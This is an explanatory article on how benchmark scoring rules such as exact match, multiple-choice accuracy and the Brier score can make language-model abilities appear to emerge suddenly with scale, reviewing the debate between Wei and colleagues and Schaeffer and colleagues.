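# How benchmark design can make AI capabilities appear to jump, and whether impressive demonstrations are most affected

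## What is an emergent ability, and how is a benchmark score produced?

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers make one by adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until its predictions fit a huge body of writing. They often build the same design at several sizes, called a model family, and compare the models on a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of questions with a procedure for scoring the answers. On many benchmarks the score rises steadily with size, but on some the small and middle-sized models score zero, or no better than guessing, while the largest ones score well. Researchers call an ability emergent when it follows this second pattern.

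Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the term its current meaning. They defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. They traced the idea to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, and to the general idea that quantitative changes in a system can change its behaviour qualitatively. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, named the two properties that made emergent abilities notable. The first is sharpness, meaning that the ability seems to go from absent to present at once. The second is unpredictability, meaning that it appears at a model size that nobody seems able to foresee.

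The definition does not strictly require a sharp jump. A skill that improved gradually over ten model sizes would also count as absent from the smallest and present in the largest if the pass mark fell between their scores. The sharpness comes from the typical curve that Wei and colleagues described, which stays at chance up to a threshold and then rises well above it. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), a summary for general readers by Wei and his co-author Rishi Bommasani, contrasts tasks on which performance grows predictably with tasks on which it surges at a particular scale. Suddenness has since become part of the definition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent abilities as ones that "appear suddenly", and then notes that the suddenness is disputed.

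### The arithmetic curve

The best-known example is arithmetic. BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests for language models, includes one on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Wei and colleagues plotted GPT-3's scores on this test against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, is a family of eight models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The smallest took about 2 × 10²⁰ operations to train and the largest about 3 × 10²³.

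GPT-3's score stayed near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations (13 billion parameters), then rose sharply. From the smallest model to the largest one under 13 billion parameters, training compute grew more than fiftyfold, but the score hardly changed. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with scores rising at about 10²³ operations (68 billion parameters). The same figure shows seven more tasks: transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, answering questions truthfully, mapping concepts such as directions onto a text grid, answering exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU), and judging the meaning of a word in context.

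The curve comes from one particular test and doesn't show how arithmetic improved in language models generally. Wei and colleagues call the task "modified arithmetic" in their appendix, and they list several other BIG-Bench tasks, including "simple arithmetic", among those that improved smoothly. The developers of GPT-3 had also run a separate test, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They wrote ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 instances of each, and required the exact answer. Their 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit addition and subtraction about half the time and everything else less than 10% of the time. The 175-billion-parameter model got every two-digit addition right, 80.2% of three-digit additions, 25 to 26% of four-digit problems and 9 to 10% of five-digit ones. Scores jumped on this test too, but the size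 of the jump depended heavily on the number of digits.

### From one question to a point on the curve

Each point on such a curve is the end of a long procedure, and at every stage somebody has to make a choice. Consider a single sum: what is 314 plus 528? The right answer is 842. (The probabilities below are invented for illustration.)

The evaluator first writes a prompt. BIG-Bench's arithmetic prompt, for example, placed two solved examples before the question. The evaluator chooses the number of examples, the wording and the layout, and these choices can determine whether a model appears to have an ability at all. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who maintain a widely used program for running benchmarks, compared two common formats in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). They used ARC Challenge, a set of science questions that nearly all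 have four options. Falcon-7B scored 40.2% when the prompt held only the question and the evaluator compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. It scored 25.9%, about the level of guessing, when the prompt listed the options under letters. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with the first format and 72.4% with the lettered one.

The model then processes the prompt as tokens, the chunks of text that it takes in and puts out; a long word such as "unscrambling" might be three of them. In GPT-3 a token averages about 0.7 of a word. Suppose that 842 is three tokens, one per digit, and that the model gives "8" a probability of 0.9, then "4" a probability of 0.6, then "2" a probability of 0.7. The whole answer has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.38. Evaluators usually work with the logarithm of that figure, the log-likelihood, because logarithms turn the product into a sum:

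log P(842 | prompt) = log 0.9 + log 0.6 + log 0.7 ≈ −0.97

Averaging over the three tokens and dropping the minus sign gives 0.32, the cross-entropy loss per token. Models are trained to minimize this loss, which tends to fall smoothly as models grow.

Benchmark designers can score a model using these probabilities or only the text it generates. Outsiders do not always have this choice, because many companies do not release their models' probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) compares open and closed models on a test of higher mathematics. It scores the open models by log-likelihood and the closed ones by their generated text, because the closed models' probabilities were unavailable.

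If the evaluator wants a written answer, a decoding rule has to turn probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it yields 842 every time as long as "8", "4" and "2" are each the most probable at their step. Random sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities and would yield 842 about 38 times out of 100. Software must then find the answer in the output. If a model writes a full sentence around the number and the software accepts only a bare number, a correct sum can count as a failure. Biderman and colleagues warn that without the extraction code, nobody can tell bad arithmetic from bad formatting.

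In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator can compute the log-likelihood of each option and take the highest as the model's answer, without having the model write anything. An option's log-likelihood is a sum over its tokens, and every extra token lowers it, so "(0,0)" can beat "no stationary points" just because it is shorter. Evaluators therefore often divide the log-likelihood by the option's length. Brown and colleagues did this for most of their tasks, but on three datasets they instead divided the option's probability by its probability without the question, because that gave better results on their development data.

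Now comes the scoring rule, the procedure that turns the output into a number. Four rules matter most for the debate about emergence.

| Scoring rule | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the whole answer equals the target, otherwise 0 | Against the target 842, the answer 842 gets 1; 832 gets 0, and so does 17 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | The share of questions on which the correct option has the highest probability | With 0.40 on the correct option and 0.35 on the runner-up, the question counts as right; swap the two figures and it counts as wrong |
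| Edit distance | The number of additions, deletions and substitutions that turn the answer into the target; lower is better | From 832 to 842 is 1; from 17 to 842 is 3 |
| Brier score | For two options, the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the correct one, averaged over questions; lower is better | A probability of 0.7 gives 0.09; a probability of 0.4 gives 0.36 |

Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy mark each question either right or wrong. Edit distance, the Brier score and log-likelihood are graded scores, which reflect partial or gradual improvement. The BIG-Bench arithmetic curve shows exact-match scores.

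The evaluator then averages over questions. If a model solves 500 sums out of 2,000, its score is 25%. How much ability that shows depends on the floor, which is the score expected from a model without the ability. On written sums graded by exact match, the floor is zero, so 25% reflects real ability. On four-option questions, the floor is 25%, the average score from guessing. Some evaluators rescale scores so that chance becomes zero, by subtracting the floor and dividing by the distance from the floor to a perfect score. A score of 40% on four-option questions then becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 20%. A common version of this formula also sets scores below chance to zero. MMLU's 57 subjects differ in size, so the score also depends on how they are weighted. Biderman and colleagues report that averaging over subjects instead of questions changes the result by several percentage points.

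The last step is to plot the average on a scaling curve, which shows test score against model size or training compute, with one point per model. The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic. For most model families, the curve has much the same shape whether the axis shows compute or parameters, since developers have tended to increase both together. The shape depends more on which model sizes exist. GPT-3 has no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a gap of nearly fourteenfold in training compute, and the jump in Brown and colleagues' own arithmetic test falls inside that gap.

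Together, such choices can reverse a conclusion even when the models stay the same. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six Norwegian models under two defensible set-ups. The models had the same architecture and two billion parameters each, and differed only in their training text. The set-ups differed in question format, length correction, scoring rule, rescaling and averaging. By the end of training, the two set-ups' rankings were largely reversed, and the model that came first under one came last under the other. Because the experiment compares models of equal size, it is not evidence about jumps.

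### What "it emerged" can mean

The claim that arithmetic emerged in GPT-3 may mean that the score jumped, that the model's behaviour jumped, or that nobody could have predicted it. People often treat these as one claim, but each needs its own evidence.

The score jumps in the published plot, and hardly anyone disputes this. Schaeffer and colleagues, the best-known critics, accept the curves and try to explain them.

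The claim that a model's behaviour jumped concerns the probabilities and text it produces, before anyone applies a scoring rule. Wei and colleagues examined this by plotting LaMDA's cross-entropy loss beside its ordinary scores for six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, including arithmetic. The loss on the correct answers kept improving in small models whose error rate on arithmetic was nearly 100%, so those models were getting closer to the right answer while their scores stayed flat. Yet on arithmetic and the other two tasks with written answers, the loss curve also bends at about the scale where the score starts to rise sharply, so a real change in behaviour remains possible. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute that behaviour jumped, arguing that the jump is mostly a measurement artifact, meaning that it comes from how the test was scored. They do not rule out emergent abilities in language models,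 but say that the ones reported so far may well be a mirage.

Whether an ability appears suddenly is a separate question from whether anybody could have predicted it. Water freezes suddenly but at a known temperature, while a gradual change can take everybody by surprise. Wei and colleagues' definition is also narrower than the popular claim that nobody could have predicted the ability. It rules out prediction by simple extrapolation from smaller models' performance, but leaves open whether a forecaster with a better measure could predict it. They did add that they could not tell from their own loss curves at what scale an ability would appear.

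Informed guesses about what a model needs to gain an ability have not had an encouraging record. When GPT-3 failed the word-in-context test, Brown and colleagues suspected its architecture or training objective and proposed a different design of comparable size. Google's PaLM, a larger model of the same general type as GPT-3, later scored above chance without that redesign. A threshold found in one model family also does not carry over to the next. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, although it had used less training compute than either.

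Emergence may also depend partly on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that, in the Pythia family of open models, emergence at a fixed model size varies with the random numbers used to start training. If the same variation appears under graded scores, some of the unpredictability comes from training itself, and changing the scoring rule will not remove it.

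## How does exact-match scoring turn gradual improvement into a jump?

A model that gets most digits right can still score close to zero under exact match. As models improve, they make fewer errors, but the score starts to rise only when many answers contain no errors. Schaeffer and colleagues give a short derivation showing how a smoothly falling loss can produce a score that seems to jump.

### From loss to score

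The derivation assumes that the cross-entropy loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N:

loss(N) = (N / c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative

Under a power law, every tenfold increase in size divides the loss by the same factor. Researchers have often found this pattern in the test loss of neural networks, but the argument doesn't depend on it, and any smooth decline would do. The loss is a negative logarithm, and undoing it gives p, the chance that a single token is right:

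p(N) = exp(−(N / c)^α)

If each token of an L-token answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, then:

exact match(N) ≈ p^L = exp(−L × (N / c)^α)

Edit distance counts the wrong tokens instead, and on average there are about L × (1 − p) of them. The true figure is slightly higher, because a model can also add or drop tokens.

The next table applies these steps to an invented model family. Its loss is 1.6 at 100 million parameters and halves with every tenfold increase in size. Each answer is five tokens long.

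| Parameters | Loss per token | p | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 0.67 | 14% | 1.6 |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 0.82 | 37% | 0.9 |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 0.90 | 61% | 0.5 |

The first tenfold increase in size removes more than one wrong token per answer, as large a gain as any later step brings, but the exact-match score barely changes. That score starts to climb visibly only between 1 and 10 billion parameters, so a reader who saw only that column might conclude that the two smallest models could not do the task.

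Longer answers make the effect much stronger, as the next table shows for four values of p.

| p | Exact match, L = 5 | Exact match, L = 50 | Wrong tokens, L = 5 | Wrong tokens, L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 0.001% | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 8% | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 61% | 0.05 | 0.5 |

A 1% relative gain in p raises the score by about L% in relative terms. If p rises from 0.90 to 0.909, exact match on five tokens goes from 59.0% to 62.1%, a relative gain of 5%. On fifty tokens it goes from 0.52% to 0.85%, a relative gain of 64%, because fifty gains of 1% compound. Edit distance is proportional to the error rate at any length, so the number of wrong tokens falls by 9% in both cases. On a plot that runs from 0 to 100%, however, 0.52% and 0.85% look the same. The large early relative gains are therefore invisible, and the score is already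 rising fast by the time it is high enough to see.

On the usual logarithmic axis, a longer answer moves the curve to the right without making it steeper. Doubling L has the same effect on the score as doubling the loss, so in the invented family, a model must be ten times as large to get the same score on an answer twice as long. In principle, the curve for a one-token answer has the same flat stretch at the bottom, but at model sizes so small that nobody tests them. Longer answers move that stretch into the range of sizes that people compare.

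### The same GPT-3 answers under two scoring rules

The derivation shows that a jump could arise this way. Schaeffer and colleagues then tested whether one had arisen in GPT-3's arithmetic. In March 2023 outsiders could query four models from the GPT-3 family, which by then included the instruction-trained InstructGPT versions. The four models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The researchers asked them to multiply two 2-digit numbers and to add two 4-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt, and then scored the same outputs twice.

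When the target had four or five digits, exact-match scores on both tasks jumped as models grew, while token edit distance improved steadily. Both metrics scored the same outputs, so the difference can only come from the scoring rule. The effect of answer length also matched the formula. Each extra digit cut exact match by a roughly constant factor, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length. With larger test sets, even the smallest models scored above zero on exact match.

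The re-scoring is better evidence about the plots than about the models. The two largest models differ 26-fold in size, and a line that looks smooth through four points could hide a bend between them. The formula also implies that the models themselves improved a good deal, and that exact match exaggerated this improvement rather than creating it. In the developers' own test, accuracy on three-digit addition jumped from under 10% at 13 billion parameters to 80.2% at 175 billion. Taking logarithms, L times the loss fell from more than 2.30 to 0.22. Whatever L is, the loss per token must have fallen more than tenfold while the model grew between 13- and 14-fold. For a three-digit answer, that raises the chance of getting each digit right from below 0.46 to 0.93.

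Critics have also questioned the replacement score, token edit distance. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, doubts that it suitably measures arithmetic skill and rejects the claim that the emergent abilities "evaporate" under it. Edit distance can be a poor guide to numerical error. If the right answer is 800, then 799 is three substitutions away although it misses by one, while 100 is one substitution away and misses by 700. Edit distance can also reward shortcuts. The product of 47 and 63 is 2,961. A model that has learned only that the last digit comes from 7 × 3, and that the result should be a little under 3,000, might write 2,841 and get half the digits right, so its edit distance would improve before it had learned to multiply.

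Wei and colleagues had already tried other scoring rules on three emergent BIG-Bench tasks with written answers. They used every rule the benchmark offered, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give credit for partly matching text. The jump appeared under all of these rules, so Wei and colleagues concluded that exact match did not fully explain it.

But partial credit is not enough to make a score proportional to the error rate. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, BLEU takes the geometric mean of the match rates for single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words, so a zero in any of them makes the score zero. A perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no run of four. In their simulations, BLEU and a variant of ROUGE both dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose only from 0.05 to 0.1. This weakens the check by Wei and colleagues but does not invalidate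 it, because the simulations do not cover BLEURT, which uses a trained model to judge how close two texts are.

### Jumps made on purpose

If a scoring rule can create a jump, it should be able to create one where nobody has seen any. To test this, Schaeffer and colleagues chose image models, for which they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article about their work, vision researchers had not been using scoring rules as harsh as those common in language research.

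In one experiment, researchers trained autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then try to rebuild it. They used CIFAR100, a collection of small natural photographs, and varied the width of the narrow layer. The average squared error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as this layer widened. The researchers then defined a new score, the share of test images whose error was below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, including 0.003 and 0.004, this score stayed low and then rose abruptly.

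The jump here comes from the cutoff rather than from p^L, since the task doesn't involve an answer of many tokens. Suppose that every image's error is within 10% of the average and that the cutoff is 0.004. When the average is 0.0045, no image passes, and when it is 0.0035, every image does. Real errors are more spread out, so the score rises more gradually, but it still doesn't reflect any progress on images whose error remains above the cutoff.

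Two further experiments copied exact match more closely. In one, the researchers trained LeNet, a small image-recognition network, in a range of sizes on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The share of digits it recognized rose smoothly with size. When they gave credit only if the network got all of K digits right, a jump appeared. The preprint by Schaeffer and colleagues gives K as one to five in its text and as six, eight and ten in its plot. It also notes that widely spaced model sizes strengthen the effect. Because the K digits are separate test images, it is much safer to assume that errors are independent here than among the tokens of one answer. On that assumption, a network that recognizes 90% of single digits gets ten out of ten about 35% of the time, and one that recognizes 99% does so about 90% of the time.

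The third experiment used small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify handwritten characters from a dataset called Omniglot. The transformers read a sequence of images with their labels and had to classify each image. Accuracy on one image rose steadily with model size, but the same kind of jump appeared when a model had to classify three images in a row correctly to get credit.

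The LeNet experiments establish that a scoring rule, such as requiring every digit in a group of ten to be correct, is enough to produce a jump without any sudden gain in ability. They can't establish that scoring produced the jumps reported for language models, because a sudden change in behaviour would give a similar curve. Schaeffer and colleagues became more cautious on this point. In the preprint of May 2023, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the published version, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities".

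### When errors are not independent

The formula assumes that each token has the same chance of being right and that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are false, but defend the formula as an approximation that matches the general shape of the published curves. How much the assumptions matter depends on where the variation lies.

Multiplying the digit probabilities within a single question does not require the digits to be independent. Each of the three factors for the answer 842 is the chance of a digit given that the previous digits were right, so the earlier figure of 0.38 is exact if the evaluator samples from the model's own probabilities. The formula also holds when the three probabilities differ, as long as p is calculated from the average loss. If p is instead their ordinary average, 0.73, the formula gives 0.39, which is slightly too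 high.

The error becomes serious when p comes from the hard parts of a long answer and someone applies it to every token. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a few "key tokens" carry most of the risk, and splits the formula in two:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here n is the length of the answer, k is the number of key tokens, and e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and the rest. Take an answer of 50 tokens in which five are each right with probability 0.90 and the other 45 with probability 0.999. The whole answer is right about 56% of the time, compared with 0.5% if all 50 tokens had probability 0.90. Its accuracy is much like that of a five-token answer, so it rises above near zero at a much smaller model size than its length would suggest. The paper predicts that k grows more slowly than n, in which case accuracy would fall far more gradually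 with length than p^L implies.

Differences between questions also raise the score. Suppose a model gets every token right on half the questions, and gets each token right with probability 0.80 on the other half. Its average p is 0.90, so the formula predicts a score of 59% at five tokens and 0.5% at fifty, but the true scores are 66% and 50%. In the extreme case where a model gets each answer either entirely right or entirely wrong, exact match equals p at any length, so any jump would have to come from the model. The more errors cluster in particular questions, the less of a jump the scoring rule can explain.

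Recent experiments on long, repetitive tasks found a different departure from the formula. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without tools. The models had to shift every letter of a string by one place in the alphabet, add long whole numbers, or multiply Pauli strings, which are sequences of symbols used in quantum mechanics. Most models answered about 100 problems at each length, and only completely correct answers counted.

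If errors were independent with a constant rate, accuracy would fall by the same factor with every added step. None of the 19 curves, each of which followed one model on one version of a task, fit this pattern. Accuracy stayed high on short problems and then dropped faster than p^L allows. The length at which half the answers were right ranged from 7 letters, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a four-letter alphabet, to 344 digits, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on addition. Under those assumptions, a model that gets half the answers right at some length should get 71% right at half that length and 25% at double. For the steepest curve, the formula that Hou and colleagues fitted gives about 89% at half the length and practically zero at double. In their formula, the error rate per step grows with the length of the task.

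Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant, independent error rate fits badly, using eight tasks, three models and 200,000 prompts. They propose a mechanism based on attention, which a transformer uses at every step to pick out the earlier tokens that matter. The parameters that control attention stay fixed throughout an answer, so a slight inaccuracy in them affects every step, and a token that the model processes wrongly early on keeps contributing to later errors. In their account, small deviations add up without causing an error until they cross a threshold, and then the model writes a wrong token. The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers and predicts that accuracy stays near 100% and then declines.

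Raju and Netrapalli's formula fitted well in most cases but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They suspect that the model switches methods as the numbers get longer, and the formula fitted again when their prompt prescribed one method. For very long tasks, their formula predicts that accuracy falls more slowly than p^L, while the law that Hou and colleagues fitted predicts that it collapses. Hou and colleagues say that their data cannot identify the mechanism, because several other formulas fit about as well.

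These experiments test each model on tasks of different lengths, whereas emergence plots compare different models on the same task. If the same pattern holds across model sizes, exact match would rise even more abruptly than p^L predicts, because a small increase in size would take models from failing most answers of a given length to getting nearly all of them right. But some of that abruptness would come from the model rather than the scoring rule, since the error rate per step would also be changing quickly. Neither paper tests this on a family of models that differ only in size. The results also may not apply to GPT-3's arithmetic, because its answers were only a few digits long and included no written working.

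### Why a smooth graded score does not refute the strict one

A model's exact-match score and its edit distance are computed from the same outputs, and both can be accurate. When exact match rises from 2% to 60%, the share of fully correct answers really has risen by that much. If edit distance fell steadily over the same models, they were improving before the rise, which is a good reason not to infer a sudden change inside them. Stanford HAI's article criticizes exact match for treating a near miss like a wild error. That is a defect for someone studying how models learn, but it may not be for someone who needs the sum to be right. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score arguably depends on what people want from it.

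A graded score can also hide a jump. Each product of Pauli strings has an overall factor, the phase, which can take four values. Suppose a model gets all 50 symbols of the product right but can only guess the phase. It scores 25% on exact match and makes 0.75 errors per answer on average. If a slightly larger model has learned to work out the phase, exact match rises to 100%, but the average edit distance falls by only 0.75 tokens, about 1.5% of the 51-token answer, even though the larger model has a new skill.

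The choice of graded score matters because exact match depends on the weakest token in an answer, whereas edit distance adds up errors over all tokens. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) uses the highest loss on any single token of the correct answer, a graded score that is closer to exact match than edit distance is. This score has no cutoff, so it changes smoothly whenever the token losses do. The paper finds that models trained on addition from different random starting points still cluster into separate groups of better and worse models on this score. Thresholding alone can't explain that split, although the split is between training runs, not model sizes.

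Progress on a graded score may not predict progress on exact match. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examines BIG-Bench's word-unscrambling task, on which exact match shows a typical jump. As models grew, token edit distance improved steadily at first, then went flat, and it was only weakly correlated with exact match. This conflicts with the p^L formula, which gives exactly one exact-match score for each value of p when answer length is fixed. A forecaster therefore could not use the formula to predict exact-match scores on this task.

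## How does multiple-choice scoring produce a flat line and then a rise?

Answer length cannot explain every jump. On many multiple-choice tests the model only has to produce one letter, yet scores on some of these tests also stay flat and then climb. Schaeffer and colleagues used a hand-annotated list of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench to check which scoring rules were involved. Emergence appeared under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 rules, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench scores use those two rules, since a very common rule would account for most of the jumps even if it caused none of them. But it is easy to show how multiple-choice accuracy could cause a jump.

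### When the correct option overtakes the best wrong one

Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on whether the model rates the correct option as more probable than every wrong one, not on the size of the gap. The table gives invented probabilities for three models from one family answering the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with four cities as options. The remaining probability in each column goes to words that are not among the options.

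| | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (correct) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Perth | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Log-likelihood of Canberra | −3.00 | −1.61 | −1.05 |
| Canberra's share of the four options | 12.5% | 40% | 70% |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Between 1 and 10 billion parameters, the probability of the correct answer, Canberra, quadruples, but the score stays at 0. The score then rises to 1 between 10 and 100 billion parameters, although the probability less than doubles. The 10-billion-parameter model gives Canberra a probability only 0.04 below Sydney's, yet it gets the same score as a model trained on no text that mentions Canberra.

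A benchmark score averages many such steps, which happen at different model sizes, so it rises over a range of sizes. The rise is steepest when the questions are about equally hard. The flat part of the curve usually lies at 25%, because a model that prefers one option regardless of the question will be right about a quarter of the time. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) note in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that smaller models are especially prone to answer A. Tempting wrong options such as Sydney can push the score below 25%. The curve stays flat while the models' gains are too small to close the gap on most questions.

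### From log-likelihood to accuracy

The last three rows of the table show the stages between a model's raw probabilities and its score. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured what each stage does to the link between performance and training compute. The full chain is:

log-likelihood of the correct answer → its probability → its share of the probability given to the listed options → accuracy

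The researchers tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and kept a separate score for every question. To get enough points on each curve, they included copies of the models saved during training. The Pythia family, for example, included models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with eight saved copies of each. For each question, they calculated the rank correlation between compute and score across the models in a family. A correlation of 1 means that more compute always came with a higher score, and a correlation near 0 means that knowing the compute did not help predict the score.

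On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct answer. Converting the log-likelihood to a probability doesn't change this, because the models stay in the same order. Comparing the correct answer only with the other listed options reduced the share to about 40%, and scoring by accuracy lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

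Part of the final drop occurs because a score that can only be 0 or 1 contains many ties, which limit how high a rank correlation can be. If a question switches cleanly from wrong to right as compute increases, and a fifth of the models are above the switch, the correlation is only about 0.69, even though compute predicts the score perfectly. Ties can't explain the drop from 90% to 40%, because both quantities vary continuously. The biggest loss of predictability on ARC Challenge therefore came before any question was marked right or wrong.

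The wrong options cause this loss. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question. The model is right if the remaining 0.6 is split evenly, with 0.2 on each wrong option, but wrong if one wrong option gets all of it. The model is certain to be right only when the correct answer has more than half of the probability, so forecasting accuracy also requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options.

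That is difficult, because the probability of the wrong options usually rises with compute too. This is probably because a model first learns what kind of answer fits. Once it has learned that the question about Australia calls for an Australian city, all four options become more probable. But the 2024 study found that among questions with the same probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones differed by many orders of magnitude. Averaging over questions doesn't cancel out these differences, because a shift from one wrong option to another affects the score only if one of them was close to overtaking the correct answer. Gains on one question therefore need not offset losses on another. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately, but they leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

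These correlations are evidence more about how predictable performance is than about how sharply it rises. A question that flips between right and wrong from one model to the next will have a low correlation with compute, but its curve will not look like a sudden new ability.

### Does the Brier score remove the jump?

The Brier score changes whenever the options' probabilities change, even slightly, so it seems like a natural replacement for accuracy. With more than two options, the evaluator takes the gap between each option's probability and its ideal value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), squares the gaps and adds them up. If the evaluator first rescales the four cities' probabilities to add up to 1, the three invented models score 1.09, 0.60 and 0.14. Lower is better, so these scores clearly show the progress that accuracy missed.

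Using LaMDA's outputs, which are available through BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) picked tasks on which the model's multiple-choice accuracy jumped and rescored them with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared, as their account of emergence predicted.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object that a model's Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about which option is right. On a test where each of four letters is correct equally often, two models that ignore the question can get different scores. One always gives A a probability of 1, so it scores 0 when A is correct and 2 when it is not, for an average of 1.5. The other gives every letter 0.25 and always scores 0.75. A model family could move gradually from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident, and its curve would show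 smooth progress.

Du and colleagues therefore treat a Brier score of 0.75 as the guessing level for four-option questions and disregard any improvement that does not bring the score below it. The LaMDA plot covers four tasks with two, two, four and five options. Its values are so low that Du and colleagues suspect Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options, which would put the guessing levels at 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beats guessing, and the jump is still there.

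Their rule is a little too strict. A model that is always certain and is right 40% of the time has a Brier score of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, much worse than guessing, although it has clearly learned something. Its accuracy would also be above chance, though, and Schaeffer and colleagues had selected these tasks because LaMDA's accuracy appeared to emerge only in larger models. If Du and colleagues are right about the division, the re-scoring shows that LaMDA's probabilities changed gradually, but not that the smaller models were gradually learning the answers.

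Measuring only the likelihood of the correct option does not solve the problem, because the wrong options may become more likely just as fast. Du and colleagues cite an experiment by Mengzhou Xia and colleagues in which correct and incorrect options both became more likely during training, and their likelihoods diverged only at the end. A test of whether a model can tell correct options from incorrect ones therefore has to compare their likelihoods. In Du and colleagues' own models, the probability of the correct choice on MMLU, the exam benchmark, rose above chance only after the training loss had fallen below a threshold.

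The Brier score doesn't restore predictability either. In the 2024 study by Schaeffer and colleagues, switching from the correct option's share to the Brier score had little or no effect on the correlations with compute, because the wrong options influence both measures. The Brier score also doesn't always smooth the curve. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models on MMLU and still saw a sharp improvement in Brier score between 10²² and 10²³ operations of training compute. Asking the questions in a different way did smooth the curve.

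### Choosing a letter is a separate skill

The ARC Challenge scores of Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B depended heavily on whether the evaluator compared the letters of listed options or the full text of the answers (the cloze format). The lettered format requires an extra step. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes it as a two-stage computation in which the model selects an answer and then connects it to a symbol. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) called the second skill symbol binding and found that models differed greatly in how well they did it. The paper suggests that training on code helps, because code constantly uses labels to refer to items in lists and dictionaries.

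*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) isolates the skill of answering by letter with a task that requires no knowledge. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours under letters. When the list was removed and the models had to give the colour itself, every model tested answered all the questions of this kind correctly. Some of the same models failed when they had to give the letter, so not knowing the answer cannot explain their errors.

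Wiegreffe and colleagues also looked for the part of the network that picks the letter. They copied the internal state from one run into another with a different correct letter and checked when the model's answer changed. In OLMo 7B Instruct, layer 24 of 32 mattered most both on the colour questions and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene. This suggests that the model uses much of the same mechanism to choose letters whatever the subject.

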